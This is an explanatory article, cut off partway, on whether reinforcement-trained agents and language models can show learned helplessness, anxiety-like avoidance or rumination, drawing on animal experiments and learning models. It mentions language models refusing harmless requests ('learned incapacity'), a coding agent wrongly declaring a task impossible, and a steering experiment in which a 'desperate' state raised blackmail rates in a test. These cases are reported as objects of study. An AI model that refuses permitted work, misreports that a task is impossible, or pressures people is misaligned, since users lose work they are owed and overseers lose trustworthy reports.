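# Can reinforcement-trained agents develop helplessness, anxiety-like avoidance or rumination-like loops?

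## What would it mean for a trained agent to be helpless, anxious or ruminating?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its equations also describe much of how people and animals learn, and psychiatrists have used them to explain why a person stops trying, avoids harmless things, or keeps going over one failure. If those explanations are right, they might also apply to artificial agents that learn in the same way. An agent that has met only failure might stop acting, and one that was punished early in training might keep avoiding a route that has since become safe.

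Researchers have looked for such behaviour in simulated agents and in language models. Simulated agents start out knowing nothing and learn in small artificial worlds, often a grid of squares with a goal and some hazards. Language models, which power chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn first from human writing and then from rewards.

### An agent with one button

Suppose an agent can either press a button or do nothing at each turn. Pressing subtracts 0.2 points. If the button works, the press also adds 1 point, for a net reward of 0.8. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0.

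The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action. In most modern agents the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *value* of an action is the agent's numerical estimate of the total future reward from taking it. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) use π for the policy, V for the value of a situation and Q for the value of an action in that situation.

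Learning runs on the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

δ = r − Q(press)

After each press, the agent adds a fraction η of the error δ to its estimate, so the new Q is the old Q plus ηδ. Suppose η is 0.1 and the estimate starts at zero. The first successful press produces an error of 0.8 and raises the estimate to 0.08. The second raises it to about 0.15, and after many presses it settles near 0.8, where the error is close to zero.

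Then the button breaks, and every press now gives a reward of −0.2. The estimate falls from 0.8 and drops below zero at the sixteenth failed press, where an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimated value stops pressing. It is right to stop, but if someone repairs the button the next day, the agent will never learn of it, because only a press could reveal the repair.

The remedy is *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn what they yield. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several ways to do it. The simplest, ε-greedy, makes the agent choose at random on a small share of turns. If that share is one turn in ten, the agent still presses the button about once in twenty turns. Even if the estimate had sunk to −0.2, three presses of the repaired button, or about sixty turns on average, would bring it back above zero.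 Boltzmann exploration gives every action some probability, higher for actions of higher value, and a "temperature" setting controls how evenly the agent spreads its choices. A third method gives the agent extra reward for actions it has seldom tried.

Most tasks run over many steps, and then the agent has to weigh rewards that lie at different distances. *Discounting* does this with a factor γ between 0 and 1: a reward k steps away counts for γ to the power k of its size. The prediction error then takes in the value of the next situation, s′, as well as the reward:

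δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The extra term passes value back to earlier states. A harmless square just before a punishing one gets a low value too, so an agent may learn to turn away well before the danger. γ can also determine which option an agent chooses. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a corridor with a reward of 0.5 close by and a reward of 1.0 farther along. With γ below about 0.89, the near reward has the higher discounted value.

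### How rewards train a language model

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compare the assistant to a character that the model writes, drawing on what it learned about people from the text. Part of post-training uses worked examples, and another part uses rewards. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe rewards as scores on the model's own outputs that make higher-scoring outputs more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

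The terms from the button example also apply to language models, with some adjustment. The model is the policy, and an action is a word or a whole answer. Training doesn't require an explicit estimate of value. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained a small language model on a game in batches of eight plays and compared each play's reward with the mean of the other seven. This mean serves as the expected reward. Training makes plays that score above it more probable and plays that score below it less probable. If all eight plays earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

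Reward training can also run over many steps in a software environment, with one reward for the outcome of the whole episode. This setting is closest to an animal experiment, because what happens to the model depends on what it does.

### Giving up, excessive caution and loops

A person who has given up no longer tries things that would work. Prasad produced behavior that looked like this in a simulated agent by penalizing every step forward. Steps forward made up 81% of an ordinary agent's actions and none of the actions of agents given the two highest penalties. A language model working as a coding agent might fail a test twice and then report that the task is impossible. Stopping is sometimes the best response to a setback. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that after each setback a model has to decide whether to persist, change its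 approach, ask for help, look for a shortcut or stop.

In a person with an anxiety disorder, excessive caution means avoiding things that are safe or worth the risk. Prasad gave agents a choice between a valuable goal at the end of a lava-lined corridor and a goal worth 15% as much that they could reach by an open route. Ordinary agents went for the valuable goal 73% of the time. Agents that also paid a penalty whenever a threat came into view chose it less often as the penalty grew, and never at the highest penalty, although they still completed the task by the open route. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is refusing a harmless request that the model could carry out. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) calls this "learned incapacity" and attributes it to training that gave low rewards to any engagement with sensitive subjects.

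Rumination is the hardest of the three to apply to trained agents. A ruminating person goes over a failure repeatedly without learning anything new or acting differently. Prasad's agents developed loop-like behavior when they received a bonus for returning to a checkpoint. With a constant bonus, they either ignored the checkpoint or circled it endlessly, and Prasad got amounts of checking between these extremes only by halving the bonus after each visit. This behavior is closer to compulsive checking than to rumination, which happens in thought. A simulated agent has little that corresponds to thought, but some training procedures replay stored experience, and a replay that kept returning to one failure would be closer to rumination.

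A language model can go over a failure in words. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in conversations where the user keeps rejecting its answers. The share of replies scoring 5 or more on their frustration scale rose from about 1% at the first turn to 34.2% by the fifth. Frustrated wording would count as part of a rumination-like loop only if the model also kept processing the failure without new information or a new attempt.

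### Function and feeling

Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, note that animal researchers write "anxiety-like" or "fear-like" to stay agnostic about whether the animal consciously experiences anything. They define such states in terms of reward and punishment. A reward is anything an animal will work for, a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid, and the accumulated experience of both produces longer-term, mood-like states. On their account, a mood is a disposition that changes how the animal responds to a wide range of later events.

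"Affect-like" has the same meaning when applied to a machine. An affect-like state results from the agent's history of success and failure and then influences its behaviour across situations, as a mood does. Calling a state affect-like does not imply that the agent feels anything.

Experimenters can therefore study the behaviour without settling whether the agent feels anything. They can record every reward and action, and change the agent's history to see how its behaviour changes. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, similarly argues that researchers can define pleasant and unpleasant states in language models by their causes and their effects on thought and action, and test for that role separately from consciousness. On the view of moral status that Williams describes, an entity with such a state would count morally only if it were also conscious.

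It is hard to show even that a state in a model plays the role of an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words and affect what the model does. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%, according to figures cited by Jhaveri and colleagues. Sofroniew and colleagues speak of "functional emotions" but draw no conclusion about whether the model experiences anything. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects that the patterns change the model's output without the wider reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that an emotion causes in an animal. Williams adds that the existing experiments do not distinguish pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements or role-play.

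The comparison with mood is weaker still, because Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting neural activity that represents the assistant's emotional state. The model may instead infer the relevant emotion anew from earlier text in the conversation. These objections do not apply to the purely behavioural claim that the agent acts in this way after this history and does not without it.

### When the behaviour counts as pathological

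Low mood can be useful. Paul and Mendl suggest that moods carry information from past experience into later decisions, since a place that has been dangerous tends to stay dangerous for a while, and a sick animal that has failed to catch prey will probably keep failing. Similarly, the agent with the broken button has correctly learned from experience not to press it, so calling the agent helpless would be a mistake.

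For a trained agent, "pathological" will mean behaviour that meets three conditions:

- It outlasts its cause.
- It spreads to situations where it does not fit.
- It costs the agent reward that an otherwise identical copy would get.

In the button example, an agent meets the first condition if it still does nothing after someone has repaired the button. It meets the second if it also ignores a different button that has always worked. A neural network can fail in this way because it uses the same weights in many situations, whereas a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each button cannot. The third condition compares the agent with a copy that never encountered the broken button, which would be earning 0.8 points a turn.

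The first condition has a precedent in psychiatry. Schulz and Scheuber note that diagnostic manuals distinguish a drug-induced disorder from an independent one partly by whether it persists after intoxication and withdrawal. They also cite Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a dysfunction that harms the person who has it. The third condition uses missed reward as a stand-in for harm, because missed reward can be counted and nobody knows whether a machine can be harmed. The comparison with a copy also comes from Schulz and Scheuber. It is easier to make with machines than with patients, because an experimenter can duplicate an agent exactly and spare one copy the history in question. The experimenter can then run both copies many times to account for the randomness in how each chooses its actions.

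Much behaviour that looks disordered fails the test. In one of Schulz's experiments, two copies of a language model played a game of two turns, answering A or B at each, and always lost 0.2 points for opening with B. One copy could earn rewards through its answers. The other was "yoked", a design taken from the experiments on helpless dogs, and received its twin's rewards whatever it answered. The yoked copies came to answer A twice in 2,369 of their 4,096 games, compared with 23 for their twins. This looks passive but is sensible, because answering B could lose them points and never earn them any. An agent that avoids what its reward still punishes is not ill. Likewise, if a chatbot turns down harmless requests because its training still penalises answering them, the fault lies in the reward.

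Prasad distinguished the cases by removing the cause of each behavior. When the checking bonus ended, the checking ended too. When the penalty for nearby threats ended, the cautious agents mostly stayed cautious, choosing the valuable goal only 20% of the time after further training. As in the button example, Prasad's explanation is that the safe route keeps working, so the agent never gets evidence that would change its estimate. These agents meet the first condition, and also the third, because they settle for a goal worth 15% as much. Prasad tested them in the world where they had learned their caution, so the second condition remains untested.

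The definition has no exact cutoff. Every learner needs some time to adjust when its environment changes, and the sixty turns that the exploring agent needed are an ordinary lag. The point at which a lag becomes too long depends on the task, so it is more useful to report its length than to argue over the label.

### Where a state sits and how it got there

A language model's history can affect it through its weights or through the text it is processing, called the context. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish the two by starting a new conversation with nothing carried over. An *in-context state* disappears because it came only from the earlier text, while a *lasting state* remains because training has changed the weights. Notes that a model writes for itself and rereads at the start of each session count as context, however old they are.

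The distinction between temporary and lasting states limits what researchers can conclude from an experiment. Gemma's frustration rises under rejection within a conversation, but a new conversation starts without it. Schulz cleared the prompt and carried only the weights into the next task, so any remaining difference between the copies had to be lasting. Researchers can claim that a treatment cured a lasting state only if the agent had one before treatment.

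States also differ in their causes. Some follow from *consequences*, the outcomes of the agent's own actions, such as rewards that never come, tools that fail or answers that a user rejects. Others follow from a *description*, a text that names or shows the state. Ben-Zion and colleagues, whose experiment Schulz and Scheuber recount, had GPT-4 read a story about a traumatic event and then fill in an anxiety questionnaire, and its score rose into the range that indicates high anxiety in people. An experimenter can also cause a state by changing the network's weights or activity directly, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with "desperate".

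Responses with different causes can look the same in one test and differ in another. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some only heard that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted alike when they could consciously see the face. When it appeared too briefly for that, the people who had only heard about the shock did not react.

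The difference matters more for language models than for simulated agents, because language models are trained on many accounts of people who despair, panic and brood. A language model that produces anxious text after a frightening story may be continuing it in the way such stories usually go. A simulated agent that stops pressing a button can't be imitating accounts of people giving up, because it wasn't trained on any.

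## How does psychiatry explain learned helplessness?

Learned helplessness is a failure to act when action would work, after exposure to outcomes the subject could not control. *Control* is the degree to which outcomes depend on the subject's actions. Psychologists first described helplessness in dogs in the 1960s, and researchers have used it as a laboratory model of depression ever since. Two of its discoverers later reversed their explanation of it. Other researchers have expressed control in equations that could apply to any learner, including an artificial one.

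### The dogs in the harness

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts the accidental discovery of learned helplessness. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs a series of shocks for an unrelated study of conditioning. Most of the dogs later failed to learn to escape shock in a different apparatus, although they only had to jump over a low barrier. *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) tested whether the cause was the shock itself or the dogs' lack of control over it.

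The experiment used 24 dogs in three groups of eight. On the first day, dogs in the escape group hung in a cloth harness with a panel on either side of the head and received 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart. Pressing a panel ended the shock. Dogs in the yoked group received the same number of shocks at the same strength, but their panels did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group's average on that trial. The remaining eight dogs received no shocks in the harness.

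A day later, each dog went into a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began through the floor. The dog could end the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it began.

| Group | Shocks in the harness | Mean failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
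|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Could end them | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | Could not end them | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| Unshocked | None | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape group did about as well as the dogs that had received no shocks, so shock alone did not cause the failures. Seligman and Maier retested the six worst yoked dogs after a week, and five of them still failed on every trial. The yoked dogs were slow to try to escape. Some occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but they learned little from this and went back to enduring the shocks.

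Seligman and Maier's explanation compares two probabilities: the chance that the shock ends if the dog presses the panel, and the chance that it ends if the dog does not. The first was much higher for the escape group, but the two were equal for the yoked group, meaning those dogs had no control over the shock. Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs learned this and expected it to hold in the shuttle box too. A dog with that expectation has little reason to jump, and when a jump does end the shock, the earlier learning makes it harder for the dog to learn that jumping works. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) later grouped the effects of uncontrollable events as motivational, cognitive and emotional.

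If helplessness comes from an expectation, earlier experience of control should protect against it. Seligman and Maier let nine more dogs learn to escape in the shuttle box before giving them inescapable shocks in the harness. Back in the box, these dogs escaped normally. In the harness, they had also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs without that experience. Another nine dogs first received shocks in the shuttle box that they could not end by jumping. This did not protect them, so familiarity with the box does not explain why the others escaped.

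An expectation should also change if the animal is made to experience contrary evidence. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs began to escape. In people, helplessness carried over between quite different tasks. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that volunteers who had sat through an inescapable noise later failed to solve anagrams, and that volunteers given insoluble problems later failed to escape a noise. Helplessness in a trained agent would be pathological if it spread in this way to situations where it was unsuitable.

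### Passivity as the default

The original account, that animals learn a belief that action is futile, does not easily explain why the effect fades so quickly. In an earlier study by Overmier and Seligman, dogs that waited 48 hours between the harness and the shuttle box escaped normally. (The dogs that still failed after a week had already failed once in the same box.) Baratta and colleagues say the effect usually lasts two to three days, which is short for such a belief. Inescapable shock also disturbed animals' sleep, feeding and social behaviour, which a belief about escape does not obviously explain.

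In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their original explanation. In their revised account, passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, and when an animal learns that it has control, that learning inhibits the reaction.

Most of the evidence comes from rats that receive tail shocks and can end them by turning a small wheel. The shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus equally whether or not the rat has control. This cluster of brainstem cells releases serotonin into regions governing fear and escape. When the rat has control, its medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects that turning the wheel ends the shock and sends a signal that quiets the raphe. Without that signal, the raphe stays oversensitive for a few days, about as long as the helplessness lasts.

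Amat, Baratta and colleagues (2005), in *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior*, tested the two accounts against each other by using a drug to silence this part of the cortex in male rats during the shocks. Rats with a working wheel still learned to turn it as quickly as untreated rats. On the original account, these rats should not have become helpless, since their actions worked and they had no reason to learn that acting was futile. Instead, their raphe responded as strongly as that of yoked rats, and they later failed to escape in the shuttle box.

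The yoked rats in the same experiment also count against the original account, because they became passive whether or not researchers silenced the cortex. If rats need this region to work out how their actions relate to relief, silencing it should have kept the yoked rats from learning that their actions were futile, and they should have stayed active. Baratta and colleagues also describe the reverse experiment, in which researchers stimulated the cortex during inescapable shock. Those rats later escaped well, though they had never had any control over the shock.

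A defender of the original account could reply that the silenced rats didn't register that turning the wheel worked, and so experienced the shocks as uncontrollable. Baratta and colleagues accept that the rats didn't register this. They distinguish goal-directed learning, which tracks what an action achieves, from habit, which ties an action to a situation regardless of its results, and they think rats can turn the wheel from habit alone. Findings in female rats support the distinction. Females learn to turn the wheel as well as males do but get no protection from it, and their brain activity suggests that they rely on habit. When a drug shifted them towards goal-directed learning, they gained the protection. An animal can therefore use its control over shocks successfully and still become passive.

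*Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revised account, argues that there is not yet enough evidence to reject the original one. But the revised account explains the timing better. The raphe recovers within days, whereas learning about control changes the cortex for much longer. Adolescent rats that had controlled their shocks were still protected as adults, 56 days later.

The two accounts have different implications for artificial agents. If animals learn that their actions make no difference, any learner that compares the outcomes of acting and not acting could become helpless in the same way. If passivity is instead a built-in reaction of the mammalian brainstem, an artificial agent should not be expected to show it unless its design or training supplies something similar. Schulz's yoked language models are relevant to the first possibility.

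### Control as a number

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, expressed helplessness as a belief that an agent holds before it has tried anything. Their example is a gambler choosing between slot machines. The gambler predicts what a machine will pay with the formula

P(r|a) = [αB(r) + N(r,a)] / [α + N(a)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- P(r|a) is the probability, in the agent's estimate, that action a will bring reward r. Here an action is a pull on a particular machine.
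- N(r,a) is the number of times that action a has brought reward r so far.
- N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a.
- B(r) is the agent's guess about reward r before any experience. Huys and colleagues make it flat, so that every possible reward is equally likely.
- α sets how much that first guess counts against experience.

α works like a count of imaginary earlier pulls that paid out according to the guess. If α is zero, the agent expects the machine to keep paying whatever it paid on the first real pull. If α is infinite, the agent learns nothing, however many times it pulls. A low α therefore means the agent believes that repeating an action will repeat its outcome. Huys and colleagues treat this as a belief in control and define the degree of control as γ = −log α. An α of 0.1 gives a γ of about 2.3, which is high control, and an α of 20 gives about −3.0, which is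 low.

Suppose an agent can choose between two machines, each of which gives between 1 and 5 points per pull. The first has given 2 points twice and 4 points three times. The agent hasn't tried the second, so it estimates that machine's average as 3. It has two pulls left and can switch machines between them.

To choose well, the agent has to count what the first pull will teach it as well as what the pull will pay. The value of pulling machine a is

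Q(a) = Σ P(r|a) × [r + max Q′]

where the sum runs over the possible rewards, and max Q′ is the value of the best choice on the next pull, once the agent has added r to its counts.

When α = 0.1, the known machine's expected payment is (0.1 × 3 + 16) / 5.1, or 3.20, because its five payments total 16 points. The new machine's expected payment on the first pull is only 3. But if it pays 5, the agent's estimate for the next pull rises to (0.3 + 5) / 1.1, or 4.82, and if it pays 4, the estimate rises to 3.91, so in both cases the agent stays with the new machine. If it pays 3 or less, the agent goes back to the known machine and expects 3.20. Averaged over the five equally likely first payments, the expected payment on the second pull is 3.66, so starting with the new machine gives an expected total of 6.66 over the two pulls.

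With α = 20, the same calculation comes out the other way:

| | Belief in high control (α = 0.1) | Belief in low control (α = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Known machine: expected payment now | 3.20 | 3.04 |
| New machine: expected payment after it has paid 5 | 4.82 | 3.10 |
| Value of starting with the new machine | 6.66 | 6.05 |
| Value of starting with the known machine | 6.39 | 6.09 |

(The last figure is 6.08 if the agent commits to pulling the known machine twice.) The preference changes at an α of about 1.8.

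On the first pull, the new machine has the lower expected payment under both beliefs, so an agent with only one pull left would choose the known machine. Exploring is worthwhile only if it improves the second pull. An agent that believes in control treats a payment of 5 as a discovery it can use again, whereas an agent that does not believe in control treats it as luck, so it has nothing to learn and no reason to explore.

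The low-control agent calculates correctly from its belief, but the belief discourages the actions that could correct it. This problem affects more choices than the one in the broken button example, in which repeated failures put the agent off a single button. The gambler with α = 20 avoids the new machine without ever having had a bad result from it, and would be just as unwilling to try any other.

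Forcing this agent to explore helps only slowly. At α = 20, it would take twenty payments of 5 in a row to raise its estimate for the new machine to 4, while at α = 0.1 one payment is more than enough. The yoked dogs that jumped the barrier, escaped the shock and then stopped jumping seem much like this agent.

Huys and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of control is too simple. It measures whether an action has a predictable outcome, which is not the same as control. If every available action always led to the same result, γ would be high and the agent would still be powerless. An animal that could influence everything except the shock would also have little control over what matters to it. The formula also takes α as given, so it does not explain how uncontrollable shocks would raise it. Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013) addressed that problem in *Learned helplessness and generalization*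 with a model in which an agent generalises what it has inferred about control from one situation to others.

### When the reward itself shrinks

A person may also stop acting because success no longer seems worth having. Psychiatrists call a reduced response to reward *anhedonia*, and it is one of the two core symptoms of depression. Huys and colleagues give it a separate number, β, in the rule that turns values into choices:

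probability of choosing a = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Since β multiplies every value, lowering β has the same effect as making every reward smaller.

For the gambler who believes in control, starting with the new machine is worth 0.27 points more than starting with the known one. This gambler picks the new machine 94% of the time when β is 10, but 57% of the time, close to a coin toss, when β is 1. The anhedonic gambler still ranks the new machine first but hardly cares about the difference, whereas the helpless gambler ranks it second.

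Anhedonia can stop an agent from acting at all if each action carries a penalty. If the agent came to value the working button's 1 point at only 0.1, while the penalty for a press stayed at 0.2, each press would lose it 0.1. The agent would then stop pressing, even though it knew the button worked. Proof that the button works could therefore help a helpless agent but wouldn't change this one's behavior.

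Experiments on rats suggest that the two can also occur separately in practice. Baratta and colleagues note that after inescapable shock rats lose some of their preference for sugar water, a common measure of anhedonia, and that rats able to end the same shocks lose just as much. Control therefore protects a rat's later ability to escape but not its preference for sugar water. β is harder to identify from behaviour alone than its name suggests, because an agent that places little value on rewards and an agent that chooses at random make the same choices. Huys and colleagues used a second task to help separate β from γ when they fitted the model to people with depression.

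### Falling back on reflexes

The slot-machine model explains why an agent would not try something new, but not why a dog would sit still through a shock when sitting still has never worked either. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose a mechanism that could explain this. Animals have built-in "Pavlovian" tendencies to approach what predicts reward and hold back from what predicts punishment, and they follow these tendencies even when doing so is useless. Newborn chicks, for example, struggled to learn to walk away from a cup of food when that was the only way to get it.

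In Dorfman and Gershman's model, two predictors run side by side. The Pavlovian one predicts reward from the situation alone. The instrumental one predicts it from the situation and the action together. The value that guides choice is a mixture:

V = wV_P + (1 − w)V_I

V_P is the value from the Pavlovian predictor and V_I the value from the instrumental one. The weight w is the probability that the setting is uncontrollable, given the rewards so far. After each trial, the predictor that gave the actual outcome a higher probability gains weight. For example, if w is 0.5 and a reward arrives to which the Pavlovian predictor gave a probability of 0.5 and the instrumental predictor 0.75, w falls to 0.4. Where actions make no difference, w tends to rise, because the instrumental predictor's extra detail doesn't improve its predictions and, with little data, makes it fit chance variation.

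Dorfman and Gershman tested this with a game in which people saw a coloured square and either pressed a key or held back. Pressing was usually rewarded for one square, and holding back for another. For a third square, which set the level of control, pressing was rewarded 80% of the time in the high-control version and 50% of the time in the low-control version, where neither response was better. People's performance showed a stronger bias towards pressing when control was low. The difference appeared in both online experiments, which had 185 and 129 participants, but it was small each time.

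The game offered only rewards, so the reflex involved was to act. The matching reflex for punishment is to do nothing. Dorfman and Gershman expect low control to strengthen this reflex too, though they did not test it. If they are right, the helpless dog stays put because it has stopped relying on its own judgement of actions and fallen back on a passive reflex, not because it has judged that staying put is best. This fits the revised account, in which passivity remains when control is absent. A simulated agent has no such reflex unless someone builds one in.

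### No control, or rare rewards?

All of these explanations assume that helplessness comes from lack of control. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, point out that uncontrollable settings usually discourage action in two other ways, because acting brings little reward on average and seldom brings any reward at all. The yoked design does not fully separate these features from lack of control. Both groups receive the same shocks, but relief follows a panel press less often for a yoked dog than for its counterpart.

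In an experiment comparing the three explanations, Teodorescu and Erev found that the frequency of reward predicted exploration better than either its average size or people's sense of control. They explain this with a model in which people decide whether to explore by recalling a small sample of past attempts. For example, if each press of a button deducts 0.2 points and has a one-in-ten chance of awarding 10, a press earns 0.8 points on average, the same as the reliable button did. But someone who recalls only five presses has a 59% chance of recalling no reward. They would then give up, even though the button is worth pressing and, in the ordinary sense, under their control.

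Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, varied control and reward separately in the same task. Their 93 participants saw three linked sliders, X, Y and Z, and tried to keep Z inside a target zone by moving X or Y. They lost 1 point for each move and earned 5 for each step with Z in the zone. During three training rounds, half the participants had weak, noisy links, so moving a slider had unpredictable effects. Separately, half had a target zone only half as wide, which made rewards harder to earn. In three test rounds, everyone had the same reliable links.

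People trained with low control made about 4.6 fewer moves per 30-step round in the test. The width of the zone made no detectable difference to how often people moved, but people with the wide zone reported feeling more in control. Those who had trained with low control and a narrow zone did no better in the test than someone who never touched the sliders.

This result supports an explanation based on control rather than rare rewards, but it does not overturn Teodorescu and Erev's result. Hew and Bramley acknowledge that the width of a zone is an imprecise way to vary how often rewards arrive. Each person also kept the same zone in training and test, so the experiment could not isolate the after-effect of earlier rare rewards. Their low-control condition combined weak links with added noise, so either could have discouraged people. The tasks also differ. People using the sliders had to work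 out how a system behaved, and Hew and Bramley suggest that curiosity and a sense of agency may matter more there than points do. Tests of artificial agents should record how often actions were rewarded as well as whether they had any influence, because an agent may give up after rare rewards without having learned anything about control.

### One expectation for many tasks

Helplessness is a problem mainly because it carries over to new tasks, from harness to shuttle box or from noise to anagrams. The Bayesian explanation is that people approach each new task with a general expectation about whether acting works. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (Granwald, Dayan and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an expectation in 279 people who played two games with different stories. In one, they met a robber and could hand over their tips or pay to fight.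 In the other, they ran a factory and could let a machine break down or pay to try to repair it. Each robber and each machine had its own hidden chance of success, between about 8% and 92%, and participants faced each one four to eight times in a row.

People's initial expectations determine whether they learn anything. If a robber demands 100 points in tips and fighting costs 25 points, fighting is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 25%. Someone who expects to win only 20% of fights hands over the tips and never discovers that this robber nearly always loses.

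Granwald and colleagues compared several models of people's choices in two games, one about keeping gains and the other about limiting losses. The best model was a Bayesian learner that began both games with the same expectation. This expectation was a reliable trait of the person. People with a more optimistic expectation reported more positive feelings in general, but the link was weak.

The explanation of learned helplessness depends on the shared expectation, but Granwald and colleagues measured expectations that people already had. They did not test whether exposure to uncontrollable outcomes lowers the expectation. The expectation they measured also concerns how likely an action is to succeed, whereas α in the slot-machine model concerns how consistent its results are. An agent could be pessimistic about one and not the other. An agent that expects to fail reliably has a reason not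 to act at all, while one that expects an unpredictable mixture of failure and success has a reason not to learn from the results when it does act.

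## How do learning models explain anxiety, low mood and rumination?

Models of helplessness describe an agent that doubts whether its actions work. A person without such doubts can still dread a choice several steps ahead, find a good result disappointing, or keep thinking about a failure instead of acting. Reinforcement-learning models of these problems change one part of an ordinary learner. The question for artificial agents is whether they have that part and whether training could change it in the same way.

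### Anxiety as distrust of later choices

An ordinary learner has little reason to fear a danger that it can avoid later. Traffic can kill a pedestrian, but someone who will reliably wait for the green light gains almost nothing by staying indoors. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, propose that anxious people lose this protection because they expect to choose badly when the danger comes. In their model, the value of action a in situation s is

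Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) × [w max Q(s′,a′) + (1 − w) min Q(s′,a′)]

The sum runs over the possible next situations s′, each with probability p(s′|s,a). Max Q is the value of the best action available in s′, and min Q is the value of the worst. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent trusts its later choices. At w = 1 it expects to always choose the best action, and at w = 0 the worst. Any w below 1 is too pessimistic, because the agent in the model always takes the highest-valued action.

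Suppose an agent at home can stay in for 2 points or set out along a path. On the path it can turn back for 0 points or walk on to a fork, where the left turn earns 10 points and the right turn loses 10. Nothing depends on chance, and γ is 1.

| Choice | Value at w = 1 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork: turn left | 10 | 10 |
| At the fork: turn right | −10 | −10 |
| On the path: walk on | 10 | 2 |
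| On the path: turn back | 0 | 0 |
| At home: set out | 10 | 1.2 |
| At home: stay in | 2 | 2 |

With w = 0.6, walking on to the fork is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10), or 2. Setting out is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0, or 1.2, so the agent stays at home. Yet if someone placed it at the fork, it would turn left and collect the 10 points. The agent prefers to set out when w is above about 0.65.

The size of the danger matters only to an agent that allows for its own mistakes. If the penalty for turning right were 100 points instead of 10, an agent with w = 1 would still set out, because it never expects to turn right. An agent with w = 0.9 would set out if the penalty were 10 points but stay at home if it were 100.

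Zorowitz and colleagues simulated a grid with one rewarding square and one harmful one. At w = 1, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, even those next to it. As w fell, negative values spread outwards and the agent took wider detours. In a similar grid, an agent learning with w = 0.6 came to expect no reward and stopped moving, which might help explain why anxiety often precedes depression. The model may also explain why treated anxiety returns. After w is corrected, the agent still has its old stored values and may need many more learning steps to revise them.

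If the model is right, anxiety should distort a choice only when later choices matter. Zorowitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Fung and colleagues in which people collected points as a virtual predator approached. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for further decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. In *Self-Efficacy Effects on Symptom Experiences in Daily Life and Early Treatment Success*, anxiety patients who believed less in their ability to cope were more likely to avoid things in daily life, which fits the model's premise but does not test its equation.

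Other evidence is less favourable. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* found that people with more anxiety symptoms felt more anxious during a task that required them to weigh reward against an unpleasant outcome, but did not choose the safe option more often. Feeling anxious and avoiding more may therefore need separate explanations.

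Avoidance also doesn't show whether a person expects to make a bad choice or expects a good choice to fail because of things outside their control. Either belief would lead them to avoid the same things, but Zorowitz and colleagues point out that a therapist would need to correct a different belief in each case.

This kind of fear can also spread in simulated agents, because they estimate one situation's value partly from the next one's (*bootstrapping*). Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the value of the best next action, so its w is 1. Some other algorithms learn the value of the actions the agent actually takes, including random exploratory ones. If such an agent explores as in the button example, taking the worse action about once in twenty turns, it learns the same values as with a w of 0.95. Those values are accurate while the agent explores, but too pessimistic if it stops exploring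 and never updates them.

Engineers sometimes add the distrust on purpose. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* discusses the same equation among methods that guard against the worst plausible future. A language model trained by comparing the rewards of whole answers stores no values for intermediate steps, so fear could not spread backwards through it in this way.

### Worry as planning for the worst

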